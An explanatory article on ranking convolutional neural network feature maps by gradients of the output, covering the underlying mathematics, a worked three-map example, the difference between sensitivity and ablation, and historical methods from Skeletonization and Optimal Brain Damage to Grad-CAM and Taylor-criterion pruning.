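# Ranking convolutional feature maps by the gradient of the network's output

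## Feature maps, gradients and what it means to rank them

Ranking feature maps by gradient estimates which internal parts of an image-recognition network matter most to one of its predictions. These networks, called convolutional neural networks, turn a picture into stacks of small grids of numbers, the feature maps, and use them to compute a score for each kind of object the picture might show. A large network has thousands of feature maps. Engineers rank them to decide which to delete when a network has to run with less computation, and researchers rank them to find out which maps a prediction depends on. The gradient suits both purposes because one backward pass through the network computes it for every map, whereas removing maps one at a time to see how the output changes takes a new run for each. The gradient gives only an estimate, and it measures something narrower than the word "importance"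 suggests.

### From pixels to a class score

A digital color picture is three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. A convolutional layer slides a small block of weights, called a filter, across these grids. At each position it multiplies the weights by the numbers underneath, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and writes the result into the matching cell of a new grid. The filter covers all the input grids at once, so a "3×3 filter" on a color image has 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 weights and produces a single number per position (Birchfield, 2026, *Introduction to Computer Vision*). The layer uses the same 27 weights at every position, so the filter responds to the same pattern wherever it appears in the picture.

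A simple function called ReLU (rectified linear unit) usually follows. It keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. For filter k, with input grids X_c, weights W_k and bias b_k, the whole step is

A_k(i, j) = max(0, b_k + Σ W_k(c, u, v) · X_c(i+u, j+v)),

where the sum runs over every input grid c and every cell (u, v) of the filter. The grid A_k is the feature map of filter k, also called a channel, and each number in it is an activation. A layer with 256 filters produces 256 maps, and each filter in the next layer reaches through all 256. In between, pooling layers shrink the maps, typically by keeping only the largest value in each small window. Nobody designs the filters. Training sets the weights, and in the first layer they often end up as detectors of edges and blobs.

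After the last convolutional layer, the network combines the maps into one number per class, the class score or logit. The network that Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) studied in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* gives an idea of the proportions: 64 filters in the first convolutional layer, 256 in each of the next four, then a layer of 4,096 units, then 1,000 class scores. A logit can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities,

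p_c = exp(z_c) / Σ_i exp(z_i),

which are all positive and add up to 1.

### The gradient at a hidden layer

To rank the maps of some layer, split the network there. Write y = g(h(x)), where h runs from the image x to the maps A = h(x), and g is the rest of the network, from the maps to one chosen output y. The output-to-activation gradient at position (i, j) of map k is then

∂y/∂A_k(i, j),

the rate at which y changes when that one activation moves slightly and every other activation in the layer stays where it is. There is one such number for every activation, so the gradient has the same shape as the stack of maps. (Hardly any change to a picture would move a single activation alone. The gradient describes g, and g does not care whether some picture could have produced the maps it receives.)

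Backpropagation computes this gradient with the chain rule. Suppose the next layer turns the activations A into new activations B. If the gradient at B is already known, the gradient at A follows:

∂y/∂A_m = Σ_n (∂y/∂B_n) · (∂B_n/∂A_m).

The procedure starts at the output, where the gradient of y with respect to itself is 1, and repeats this step layer by layer toward the image. A unit's gradient is a sum over all the paths from that unit to the output. Each path contributes the product of the weights along it and the slopes of the nonlinear functions it crosses, as Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) set out in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*. Backpropagation computes this sum without listing the paths.

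Each kind of layer has its own rule for passing the gradient back, and Simonyan and colleagues give the relevant ones. A convolution convolves the gradient with the same filter, flipped. Max pooling sends the whole gradient to the position that held the largest value and nothing to its neighbors. A ReLU passes the gradient where its input was positive and blocks it elsewhere. The textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* gives a numerical example of the ReLU rule. The inputs are [1, 0; −1, −10], with the semicolon separating the rows of a 2×2 grid, and the gradient arriving from above is [0.4, 1.1; −0.5, −0.1]. The ReLU passes back [0.4, 0; 0, 0]. The largest entry, 1.1, is blocked because the input at that position was zero.

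Training also uses a backward pass, but it starts from a measure of error instead of y and then adjusts the weights, which stay fixed during ranking. A single backward pass computes gradients at every hidden layer, so it is enough to rank the feature maps at any of them.

### Logit or probability

The definition leaves y open, and the choice affects the ranking. The obvious candidates are the logit of the class, z_c, and its probability, p_c. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, work out how a gradient passes through softmax: ∂p_c/∂z_i = p_c(δ_ic − p_i), where δ_ic is 1 if i = c and 0 otherwise. For any activation a in a hidden layer, the chain rule then gives, after some rearranging,

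∂p_c/∂a = p_c(1 − p_c) · [∂z_c/∂a − Σ_{s≠c} α_s · ∂z_s/∂a], with α_s = p_s/(1 − p_c).

The term in brackets is the logit's gradient minus a weighted average of the other logits' gradients, with more probable classes given more weight. So the gradient of a probability compares classes, unlike the gradient of a logit, which concerns only one class.

The factor in front of the bracket is 0.25 when the probability is one half, about 0.01 when it is 0.99, and about 0.001 when it is 0.999. This doesn't change the ranking within one image, because the factor multiplies every map's gradient equally. But in an average over many images, the ones the network classifies with near certainty contribute almost nothing. The gradient of a logit doesn't have this factor.

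The bracket, by contrast, can reorder the maps even within one image. Lerma and Lucas consider an activation that raises every logit at the same rate K. Changing this activation doesn't affect any probability, so the probability gradient is zero, while the logit gradient is K, which may be very large. Ranking by the logit gradient could put such a map at the top even though it doesn't help distinguish the classes.

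Simonyan and colleagues used logits rather than probabilities to generate synthetic images typical of a class. They argued that an optimizer can raise a class's probability just by lowering the scores of other classes, and the images they got from probabilities were less distinct. But the probabilities don't determine the logit gradients. In *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) observe that adding the same function of the image to every logit can change the logit gradients arbitrarily while leaving all the probabilities unchanged. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) uses this to alter a classifier so that every logit depends strongly on the activations in one corner of the final pooling layer, without changing the softmax outputs. The alteration badly distorts heatmaps computed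 from the logits but doesn't affect those computed from the softmax outputs. Such a drastic result requires tampering with the network. In ordinarily trained networks the logit gradients tend to be well structured, which Srinivas and Fleuret treat as a puzzle, since nothing in softmax requires it.

Experiments suggest that each gradient is a good guide to what raises the quantity it comes from. Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, nudged the pixels of test images along the gradient of the correct class's logit, and the logit rose. When they nudged the pixels along the weighted comparison in the bracket above, the probability and the accuracy rose instead. They also tested a classifier of bird species on images with a serious runner-up class. The runner-up's share of the top two classes' combined probability averaged 0.288. When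 they kept only the regions that a heatmap marked as favoring the runner-up and blurred the rest, this share rose to 0.461 with a heatmap computed from logits and to 0.759 with one computed from probabilities.

However, no choice of output works best for every method. According to *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024), the family of heatmap methods that includes Grad-CAM does better with probabilities, methods that integrate gradients do better with logits, and results for plain gradients vary. Lerma and Lucas generally favor probabilities, but not for methods prone to vanishing gradients, such as Grad-CAM.

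The choice between the logit and the probability should probably depend on the question. The logit suits "what drives up the score for cat?" and the probability suits "what favors cat over the alternatives?" The difference between two logits, z_cat − z_dog, also suits the second question. Anything added to both logits cancels out, and the gradient of the difference does not shrink as the probability nears 1. Eriksson and colleagues included this difference, using the strongest competing class for the second logit, and it also raised the probability and the accuracy.

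### A worked example with three maps

Take y to be a logit, and suppose the layer of interest has just three maps, each 2×2. Let s1, s2 and s3 be the sums of their activations, and let the rest of the network compute

y = min(s1, 3) + 0.5·s2 + 0.75·s3.

The first map's total, s1, counts toward the score only up to 3. A real network can easily contain such a cap, since min(s1, 3) equals 3 − ReLU(3 − s1). *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) uses a function of the same form, 1 − ReLU(1 − x), to show how a gradient can miss an input that matters. For one image, the maps have the values in the table, and the score is 3 + 2 + 1.5 = 6.5.

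| Map | Activations | Sum | Gradient at every position | Fall in y when the map is set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | [4, 0; 0, 0] | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| A2 | [1, 1; 1, 1] | 4 | 0.5 | 2 |
| A3 | [0, 0; 0, 2] | 2 | 0.75 | 1.5 |

The gradient is the same at every position of a map because y depends only on the sums. It is zero throughout A1 because s1 is past the cap, so small changes in activation there don't affect y. Ranking the maps by gradient gives the order A3, A2, A1.

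The last column comes from ablation, which replaces a map with zeros (or some other fixed value), reruns the rest of the network, and measures how the output changes. The order is now A1, A2, A3, the reverse of the previous order.

Two different things produce this reversal. A2 and A3 swap places because of how much activation each has. Each unit of activation in A3 adds more to the output, but A2 has twice as much activation. Ancona and colleagues give an investment example. Suppose your capital in ten years will be 1.05 times one investment plus 10 times another, and you put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second. The gradients are 1.05 and 10, so the next dollar would earn more in the second investment. Yet the first accounts for $105,000 of the final capital and the second for only $10,000. This model is linear, so the reversal doesn't depend on the nonlinearity of neural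 networks.

A1 drops from first to last for another reason, saturation, which means that the output depends on a unit but the local gradient at that unit is near zero. Ancona and colleagues show that the effect of setting a feature to zero equals the feature's value times the average gradient between zero and that value. As A1 increases from 0 to 4, the gradient is 1 for the first three quarters of the way and 0 for the last quarter. The average is therefore 0.75, and 0.75 × 4 gives the ablation effect of 3. The gradient at the actual image misses this effect because it is taken only at the end of the path, where it is 0.

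### Sensitivity, contribution and removal

So which map is the most important? The word covers at least three questions, and it helps to keep them apart.

Sensitivity is how much the output would change if the map changed slightly. The gradient measures this exactly, so A3 is the right answer if the question is about sensitivity. Sensitivity is useful to someone who wants to alter a prediction with the smallest possible change, but it is a poor guide to how much of the present output comes from each feature. In *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, Koenen and Wright (2024) trained a network on simulated data in which one variable simply added its own value to the outcome. The gradient for that variable was close to 1 on every example, whether the variable had raised the outcome a lot, raised it a little or lowered it. They argue that much of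 the disagreement between attribution methods arises less from differences in quality than from the methods measuring different things.

Ablation measures the effect of removal, which is how the output changes without the map. Contribution is how much of the output the map accounts for, and the contributions of all the maps should add up to the total. In the three-map example, removal and contribution give the same numbers (3 + 2 + 1.5 = 6.5), but only because the score is a sum of separate terms, one for each map.

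When feature maps interact, the effect of removing one can differ from its contribution to the output. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) describes a network with two inputs, both equal to 1, whose output is their sum capped at 1. Setting either input to zero leaves the output at 1, because the other input is enough, and the gradients are also zero. Setting both to zero reduces the output to 0. Gradients and single removals therefore assign no importance to either input, although the two together account for the whole output and half each seems a fair division. If two feature maps duplicate each other in this way, ablating them one at a time will miss both.

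The effects of removing inputs one at a time can also add up to more than the output. Suppose the output is the smaller of two inputs, with values 1 and 3. Removing either one lowers the output from 1 to 0, so the two effects add up to 2. Sundararajan and colleagues compare two principled ways of dividing the credit in this case. One gives all of it to the smaller input and the other splits it evenly, and they concede that preferring one result over the other seems "somewhat subjective". Ablation, by contrast, has a definite answer once you have decided what to replace the map with, which is a reason to check rankings against it rather than against a notion of true contribution.

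The choice of reference value, or baseline, can change the ranking. In the simulation by Koenen and Wright, another variable also added its own value to the outcome and averaged 2. Its contribution averaged about 2 when measured against zero and about 0 when measured against its own mean. The same applies to maps. Suppose A2 had the activations [1, 1; 1, 1] on every image in the collection. Replacing it with zeros lowers the score by 2, but replacing it with its average leaves the score at 6.5, and A2 drops from second place to last. For a map that comes out of a ReLU, zero can naturally be read as the filter having found nothing. But if the map is always active, setting it to zero gives the rest of the network an input it has never received.

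### One image, one class, or the whole picture

The rankings above hold for a single image. Suppose A1 sums to 2 instead of 4 on another image of the same class, with the other maps unchanged. The cap then has no effect, the gradient for A1 is 1, and A1 moves from last place to first. Averaging the gradients over the two images gives 0.5, 0.5 and 0.75, an order that matches neither image. *Robust Explainability* (Nielsen, Dera and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes local explanations, which concern one decision, from global ones, which concern the whole model. A ranking for a class falls between the two, because it depends on which images were averaged as well as on the network.

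In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) show how much the choice of class matters. They took AlexNet, an early convolutional network, trained to recognize 365 kinds of places, and disabled one filter at a time by setting its weights and bias to zero, which blanks its map for every image. Removing a filter in the last convolutional layer that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but it lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. Removing a filter that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. For more than half the filters in that layer, removal lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points, although no single removal changed overall accuracy by as much as 1 point. A map can therefore correctly rank near the bottom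 for the whole dataset and near the top for bedrooms.

A ranking of maps is also different from a heatmap, the colored overlay that most people associate with explanations of image networks. Both can start from the same block of gradients, with one value for every map, row and column. A ranking combines the values across rows and columns into one number per map, while a heatmap combines them across maps into one number per location. Birchfield trained a small network to tell cats from automobiles after adding a white square to the corner of every automobile picture. On test pictures with the square, the brightest point of the heatmap fell inside it 96% or 100% of the time, depending on the method. The heatmap shows where the shortcut is in the picture, but one has to rank the maps to find which of the 16 in the network's last convolutional layer carry it.

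## 1989 to 2015: the first rankings of hidden units by gradient

Researchers used gradients to decide which hidden units to delete long before anyone used them to explain what a feature map contributes to a prediction. The early networks had only a few units or a few thousand weights, but removing each part in turn still took too long.

### Skeletonization and the slope of a gate

Mozer and Smolensky wanted to find the units a trained network could do without, partly to shrink the network and partly to understand it. In *Skeletonization* (1989) they begin with the obvious clue, the size of a unit's outgoing weights, and explain why it can mislead. The effects of several large weights may cancel out. The units that receive them may be close to saturation, or may have little influence of their own. And if a unit's activity hardly varies, a constant could take its place. So they define the relevance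 of unit i by what happens without it,

ρ_i = E(without unit i) − E(with unit i),

where E is the network's error on the training set. Measuring this directly takes a pass through the training set for every unit. To avoid that, they imagine a gate α_i that multiplies the activation o_i on its way out of the unit. At α_i = 1 the unit works normally, and at α_i = 0 it has no influence. The slope at α_i = 1 then gives an estimate of the whole drop:

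ρ_i ≈ −∂E/∂α_i.

The score can be computed without changing the gate. By the chain rule, ∂E/∂α_i equals o_i · ∂E/∂o_i, so apart from the sign the score is gradient × activation, with the error as the chosen output. *Pruning neural networks without any data by iteratively conserving synaptic flow* (Tanaka, Yamins and colleagues, 2020) puts the score in a family of gradient-times-value measures that also includes the Taylor criteria of later pruning work.

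In the three-map example, with the class score in place of the error and one gate per map, the estimates are 0 for A1, 2 for A2 and 1.5 for A3. The estimates for A2 and A3 equal their ablation effects, whereas the plain gradient ranked these two maps in the wrong order. A1 still gets 0 instead of 3, because saturation makes its gradient zero and multiplying that by the activation still gives zero.

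The choice of error function also affects the ranking. The slope of the usual squared error shrinks as the output approaches its target, so examples the network has already learned contribute almost nothing to the estimate. Mozer and Smolensky show this with a network of four binary inputs and two hidden units. Its output should be on when inputs A and B are both on, or when all four inputs are off. One hidden unit learns the rule, which accounts for 15 of the 16 cases, and the other learns the exception. With the squared error, the average relevance over 100 runs was 0.029 for the rule unit and 0.033 for the exception unit, which wrongly ranks the exception unit higher. The network learns the exception last, so that one case has the largest remaining error and dominates the sum. With the absolute error, |target − output|, the average was 1.49 for the rule unit and 0.17 for the exception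 unit.

The estimate ranked inputs well. In one task, two of seven input features were enough to sort toy trains into two groups. Repeatedly removing the lowest-ranked input and retraining left a sufficient pair in all 100 runs, compared with an expected 9.5% of runs for random removal. The estimate was worse at predicting how much removing an input would raise the error, though the method uses only the ranking. In another small network, where a single input was enough to solve the task, removing that input raised the error by 5.36, while the estimate was 0.46.

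### Why Optimal Brain Damage needed second derivatives

In *Optimal Brain Damage* (1990), Le Cun, Denker and Solla ranked individual weights instead of units. They expand the change in the error E as a Taylor series in the changes δu_i to the weights:

δE = Σ_i g_i δu_i + ½ Σ_i h_ii δu_i² + ½ Σ_{i≠j} h_ij δu_i δu_j + higher-order terms,

where g_i is the gradient of the error with respect to weight i and the h_ij are its second derivatives. Training stops, ideally, at a minimum of E. There every g_i is zero, and the first-order term says nothing about which weights matter. Le Cun and colleagues therefore drop it. They also drop the terms that couple different weights, since a network with 2,600 weights has about 6.5 million second derivatives, and they ignore the higher-order terms. Deleting weight k means δu_k = −u_k, which leaves the saliency

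s_k = h_kk u_k² / 2.

A backward pass that costs about as much as computing the gradient provides the h_kk.

The same argument would apply to Skeletonization if it measured relevance with the error used in training. Scaling a unit's activation by α has the same effect as scaling all its outgoing weights by α, so if the error is flat with respect to those weights, it is also flat with respect to the gate. But Mozer and Smolensky train on the squared error and measure relevance with the absolute error, whose slope at the output stays the same size however close the output gets to the target. The gradient of a class score, such as the logit for "cat", need not vanish at a minimum either, because training minimizes the error and not the score. First derivatives are therefore still informative about what drives a score, even in a fully trained network.

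Le Cun and colleagues tested their saliency measure on a network that read handwritten digits and had 2,578 adjustable weights. Deleting the least salient weights first raised the error much less than deleting the smallest weights first. Random deletion raised the error too much to fit on the same plot. The predicted error matched the actual error until about 800 weights, or about 30%, were gone, after which the terms left out of the prediction became significant. With retraining, the network's performance barely fell until 60% of the weights were gone. Hassibi and Stork (1992) objected in *Second order derivatives for network pruning* that the method often removes the wrong weights, and they restored the second derivatives that couple one weight with another.

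### The gradient of one image, taken at the pixels

A pruning score sums over a training set, because the aim is a smaller network that still works on everything. Explaining a single prediction calls for a gradient at a single image. Simonyan and colleagues computed one in 2013. If the class score were a linear function of the image, they reason, the size of each pixel's weight would show how much that pixel matters. A deep network is far from linear, but near a given image I₀ its score is approximately

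S_c(I) ≈ wᵀI + b, with w = ∂S_c/∂I at I₀.

Simonyan and colleagues took the absolute value of each entry of w, kept the largest of the three color values at each pixel, and displayed the result as a heatmap. A bright pixel is one where a small change would move the score a lot. To check that the bright regions relate to the object, they used them to draw boxes around objects in a 2013 localization contest. The correct box was missing from their top five guesses for 46.4% of images. The winner's error rate was 29.9%, but the winner had trained on boxes, while they had used only image labels. Later researchers tested more directly whether such heatmaps reflect what a network uses.

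Simonyan and colleagues note that their techniques can visualize activity in any layer, but what they ranked was pixels.

### Three gradients for ranking maps

Lo, Cohen and Ding (2015) took the gradient back only as far as the hidden layers. Their paper, *Prediction Gradients for Feature Extraction and Analysis from Convolutional Neural Networks*, presented at a conference on face and gesture recognition, defines three quantities, each built on the one before.

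The prediction gradient of a unit with activation o is the list of derivatives of all the network's outputs,

∂y/∂o = ⟨∂y_1/∂o, …, ∂y_T/∂o⟩,

where T is the number of classes. For ranking they use the entry for the correct class; the others could help to explain mistakes. They remark that training already calculates this quantity. That is a little loose, since the backward pass in training starts from the loss and not from y.

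The class gradient is the mean of the prediction gradient over all images of one class. Averaging makes sense only if those images have similar gradients. In what they call a preliminary check, Lo and colleagues looked at three photographs each of three people and found that largely the same maps had high values for the same person.

The convolutional gradient reduces a whole map to one number with the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of squares:

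G_k = √( Σ_{i,j} (∂y/∂A_k(i, j))² ).

Squaring discards the sign, so a map that lowers the class score can rank as high as one that raises it. Position is also lost in the sum, which Lo and colleagues accept as unavoidable if each map is to have a single score. The formula does not use the activations. In the three-map example the norms are 0, 1 and 1.5, which rank the maps in the same order as the plain gradient and the reverse order of ablation. If A3 had a gradient of −0.75 everywhere instead of 0.75, its norm would still be 1.5.

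The norm also grows with the number of positions in a map, which matters when one ranking includes maps from different layers. In the network that Lo and colleagues used, a first-layer map has 49 times as many positions as a third-layer map if the convolutions have no padding. If the gradients were the same size at every position, the first-layer map's norm would be seven times as large.

### Knocking out maps in a face recognizer

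The network was deliberately tiny, with three convolutional layers of 5, 8 and 10 maps, a hidden layer of 20 units, and hyperbolic tangent (tanh) activations, which range from −1 to 1. The Yale face database has pictures of 15 people, each photographed under 11 conditions, and the network learned to recognize the people from three quarters of the pictures. The reported error of 4.88% corresponds to two mistakes on 41 test pictures.

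Lo and colleagues ranked all 23 maps for each of five people. The extremes were as follows.

| Person | Strongest map | Norm | Weakest map | Norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | layer 1, map 5 | 0.25153 | layer 3, map 2 | 0.03227 |
| 12 | layer 1, map 5 | 0.08089 | layer 3, map 6 | 0.01925 |
| 7 | layer 1, map 5 | 0.02247 | layer 3, map 6 | 0.00728 |
| 10 | layer 3, map 1 | 0.00369 | layer 3, map 6 | 0.00071 |
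| 14 | layer 3, map 5 | 0.00202 | layer 3, map 2 | 0.00025 |

The strongest map for person 15 has about 125 times the norm of the strongest map for person 14, yet for any one person the strongest map has only three to eight times the norm of the weakest. A common factor seems to scale all of a person's gradients. If the outputs are softmax probabilities, p(1 − p) would have this effect, and person 14 would be someone the network recognizes with near certainty. The narrow range within each person is also hard to reconcile with the conclusion that each identity has a "sparse" pattern.

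Maps 2 and 6 in the third layer were the two weakest for all five people. The ranks of other maps varied from person to person. For example, map 5 in the third layer ranked first for person 14 but among the weakest eight for person 12.

To test the rankings, Lo and colleagues set the strongest maps to zero one after another until ten were gone, then did the same with the twenty weakest. They measured the error on the person whose ranking they were using and on everyone, using all the pictures, including those from training. The network usually still worked after losing one or two strong maps, but from the third onward the error climbed steeply. The network failed to recognize person 12 after four removals and person 10 only after eight. With all ten gone, the error was close to 100% whichever person's ranking they had used (guessing among 15 people would give 93%). Removing ten weak maps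 left the overall error below 25%, and for many of the rankings it was still below 50% after fifteen.

Some results did not follow the ranking. The error on person 12 jumped once the seven weakest maps were removed, then fell after two more removals. Lo and colleagues suggest that some weak maps hurt performance. The later removals may also have happened to offset the earlier ones, since each step measures the effect of all the maps removed so far, not just the latest. With 11 pictures per person, a single picture changes the error by 9 percentage points. When Lo and colleagues removed the maps ranked strongest for person 7, other people became unrecognizable before person 7 did. In a follow-up on the same network, *Understanding Deep Networks with Gradients* (2015), Lo and Ding conclude that strong units are useful across classes.

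### What a network of 23 maps could show

The gap between removing strong maps and removing weak ones is large, and a meaningless score seems unlikely to produce it for five people. But the rankings suggest that part of the gap comes from removing most of a single layer. The four strongest maps for person 12 are maps 5, 2, 4 and 3 of the first layer, which has only five. Removing them leaves every later layer dependent on map 1, which, according to Lo and colleagues, doesn't seem to detect much. Recognition fails at exactly that point. None of the eight weakest maps for person 12 is in the first layer. For person 14, the bottleneck is the third layer, which contains seven of the eight strongest maps. The three maps left there include the two weakest in the network.

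Perhaps removing almost any four first-layer maps would have ruined the network. Randomly removing the same number of maps from each layer would have settled this, but Lo and colleagues report no such test. Le Cun and colleagues had compared their saliency with random deletion 25 years earlier. Zero is also an awkward replacement value because it is the middle of a tanh unit's range, so setting a map stuck near −1 to zero would change its output substantially.

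Lo and colleagues read a low score as a sign that a map has become irrelevant, perhaps through saturation or by fitting noise. Small outgoing weights or saturation in later layers would lower the score directly, but saturation of the map's own units would not, because the gradient is taken at their output and doesn't pass through their tanh. The same three researchers were more cautious a year later. In *RandomOut* (2016), Cohen, Lo and Ding add up the absolute gradients of the training loss over a filter's weights, and reset the filter to random values when the total is nearly zero. They note that a low total may only mean that training has finished. If the error is still high, the network may have stopped using the filter, but the filter may also have overfitted the batch, or it may extract something useful that can't be adjusted to fix the current errors. Resetting filters raised the accuracy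 of a much larger network by a median of 3.3 percentage points. This supports using the gradient to find filters that have stopped learning, which is a different task from explaining a prediction.

The 2015 paper also claims, too broadly, to be the first, as far as its authors knew, to investigate how to understand a convolutional network's concepts in terms of its units. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), Zeiler and Fergus had visualized what activates intermediate feature maps. In *Analyzing the Performance of Multilayer Neural Networks for Object Recognition* (2014), Agrawal, Girshick and Malik had ranked the 256 filters of a network's fifth convolutional layer separately for each of 20 object classes, by the weight that a simple linear classifier gave them. Most classes needed 30 to 40 filters to reach 90% of full performance, and different classes relied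 on largely different filters. In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (2014), Zhou, Khosla and colleagues had asked paid workers to name what each unit responds to. For about 60% of units, the chosen label fitted more than three quarters of the images that activated the unit most strongly.

None of these studies ranked whole feature maps by the gradient of the network's own output and then removed them to test the ranking. Lo and Ding trained a larger network on small color photographs of objects for their follow-up, but they used it to study images altered to fool a classifier and did not repeat the knockout experiment on it.

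## 2016: Grad-CAM weights and the Taylor criterion

Lo and colleagues had reduced each map's gradients to one number with a norm, which discards the sign and ignores the activations. In 2016 two groups published other reductions, and both are still in use. Researchers at Virginia Tech and Georgia Tech averaged the gradient over each map to produce heatmaps that explain a prediction. To make networks smaller, a group at NVIDIA multiplied the gradient by the activation before averaging.

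### Class activation mapping

The averaged gradient generalizes a method that needs no gradient at all. In many image networks, several densely connected layers separate the last feature maps from the class scores, so no single weight says how much a map counts toward a class. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, replaced those layers with global average pooling, which reduces each map to its mean activation, and one linear layer. With Z positions per map, and leaving out the bias, the score of class c is

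y_c = Σ_k w_k · F_k, where F_k = (1/Z) Σ_{i,j} A_k(i, j).

Each map now has exactly one weight w_k for each class. Swapping the order of the sums gives

y_c = (1/Z) Σ_{i,j} Σ_k w_k · A_k(i, j).

The inner sum has one value per position, and the grid of these values is the class activation map. Enlarged to the size of the picture, it shows which regions raised the score. Its values average to the score. The score is also exactly the sum of the contributions w_k · F_k from each map k, and setting map k to zero lowers the score by that map's contribution.

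The drawback is that the network has to be rebuilt and retrained. When Zhou and colleagues converted a VGG network this way, its error rose from 31.2% to 33.4% on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes.

### From a classifier weight to an average gradient

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, leave the network as it is and compute a weight for each map from the gradient of the logit:

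α_k = (1/Z) Σ_{i,j} ∂y_c/∂A_k(i, j).

Applying this formula to a network with global average pooling shows where it comes from. In such a network, each activation of map k is multiplied by w_k/Z in the score, so the gradient is w_k/Z at every position, and its mean, α_k, is also w_k/Z. Since Z is the same for every map in the layer, ranking the maps by α_k gives the same order as ranking them by their classifier weights.

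In other networks the gradient can vary between positions and between images. The weight α_k is then part of a linear approximation of the rest of the network, with one slope for each map. This approximation ignores variation in the gradient within a map, which later methods try to account for. The Grad-CAM weights also generally have to be recomputed for each image, whereas the classifier weights give one ranking of the maps for a whole class.

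The second step produces the heatmap:

L(i, j) = ReLU( Σ_k α_k · A_k(i, j) ).

Where a map is active, it brightens the heatmap if its weight is positive and darkens it if the weight is negative. The ReLU then sets negative totals to zero, because the heatmap should show only what supports the class, and negative regions probably belong to something else in the picture.

Selvaraju and colleagues tested the heatmaps by drawing a box around the brightest region. On ImageNet's validation images, with the 16-layer network VGG-16, the class or the box was wrong for 56.5% of images when the network had one guess and for 46.4% when it had five. The error rates were 57.2% and 45.1% for class activation mapping, which used a retrained network, and 61.1% and 51.5% for the pixel gradients of Simonyan and colleagues.

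### The weights rank the maps and the heatmap merges them

Only the first step of Grad-CAM ranks feature maps. The last convolutional layer of VGG-16 has 512 maps, so this step produces 512 weights that can be sorted. The second step adds the weighted maps into a single 14×14 grid. The resulting heatmap alone doesn't show whether a bright spot comes from one map or from fifty.

In the three-map example, the weights are 0, 0.5 and 0.75, the same order as the plain gradient. The heatmap is

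0 · A1 + 0.5 · A2 + 0.75 · A3 = [0.5, 0.5; 0.5, 2].

The bright corner combines 0.5 from A2 with 1.5 from A3. A1 leaves no trace, although removing it would lower the score the most.

Because the weights are signed, sorting them from highest to lowest puts the maps that count most strongly against the class at the bottom and the irrelevant ones somewhere in the middle. Selvaraju and colleagues use the negative weights by flipping the sign of the gradient. The resulting heatmap marks regions whose removal should make the network more confident in the class.

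In a comparison of design choices, the Grad-CAM researchers also took the absolute value of every gradient before averaging, so that a map with strong evidence against the class gets a large positive weight. This can reorder the maps drastically, yet the localization error with one guess fell slightly, from 59.7% to 58.2%. Removing the final ReLU instead raised the error to 75.0%. (These figures come from a simpler procedure with one crop per image.) Most ImageNet photographs show only one kind of object, as the researchers point out, so the test rarely penalizes a heatmap for highlighting the wrong class. Good localization is therefore weak evidence that the weights rank the maps correctly.

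The heatmap can still be useful without a ranking, because knowing where in the picture the evidence lies can be enough to correct a network. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network on pictures from an image search to tell doctors from nurses, and the heatmaps showed that it relied on faces and hairstyles. In the training pictures, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After they added male nurses and female doctors while keeping the number of pictures the same, accuracy on a more balanced test set rose from 82% to 90%.

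### Estimating the loss without a map

A large network trained on ImageNet can be adapted to a narrow task, such as telling bird species apart, but it remains slow on a small device. In *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*, Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016) make such a network faster by adapting it to the task, then repeatedly removing the least important feature map and training a little more.

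The direct way to find the least important map is to remove each one in turn and measure how the loss changes. They call this the oracle. VGG-16 has 4,224 convolutional feature maps, so a single decision would take 4,224 evaluations on the training data. A first-order Taylor expansion gives a much cheaper estimate. Let C be the loss and h the current value of one activation. Expanding around h and moving to zero gives

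C(0) ≈ C(h) − h · ∂C/∂h,

so the estimated change is −h · ∂C/∂h. (Molchanov and colleagues describe this as an expansion near zero, but the gradient they use is the one at the current activation.) Removing a map sets all M of its activations to zero together, and to first order their effects add up. The score is the size of the average effect:

Θ_k = | (1/M) Σ_{i,j} A_k(i, j) · ∂C/∂A_k(i, j) |.

Except for the absolute value and the division by M, the Taylor criterion is the slope of the loss with respect to Mozer and Smolensky's gate, with one gate for each map.

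Molchanov and colleagues leave the second-order remainder out of the estimate mainly because it takes a lot of computation, but they also argue that ReLU tends to keep it small. The error can still be large, though. In the three-map example, the estimate for A1 is off by 3 even though the score has no curvature on either side of the cap on s1, because the whole error comes from the kink between the two straight pieces. Gradient × activation gives the same 0, 2 and 1.5 as Mozer and Smolensky's gates when it uses the class score instead of the loss and sums instead of means. These values rank the maps A2, A3, A1, which differs from both the gradient ranking and the ablation ranking.

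### Where to take the absolute value

Suppose a map raises the loss by 1 at one position and lowers it by 1 at another. Removing the map removes both effects, so to first order the loss stays the same. Averaging over positions before taking the absolute value correctly gives 0. Taking the absolute value first would overestimate the change, because it gives 1, the average size of the two effects.

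Across images, Molchanov and colleagues reverse this order, taking the absolute value for each image before averaging. By the end of training the average gradient is close to zero, which is why Le Cun and colleagues dropped first derivatives in Optimal Brain Damage. The signed products would therefore nearly cancel out for every map, and taking absolute values first prevents this. If the products are normally distributed around zero with standard deviation σ, their average absolute value is σ√(2/π), or about 0.8σ.

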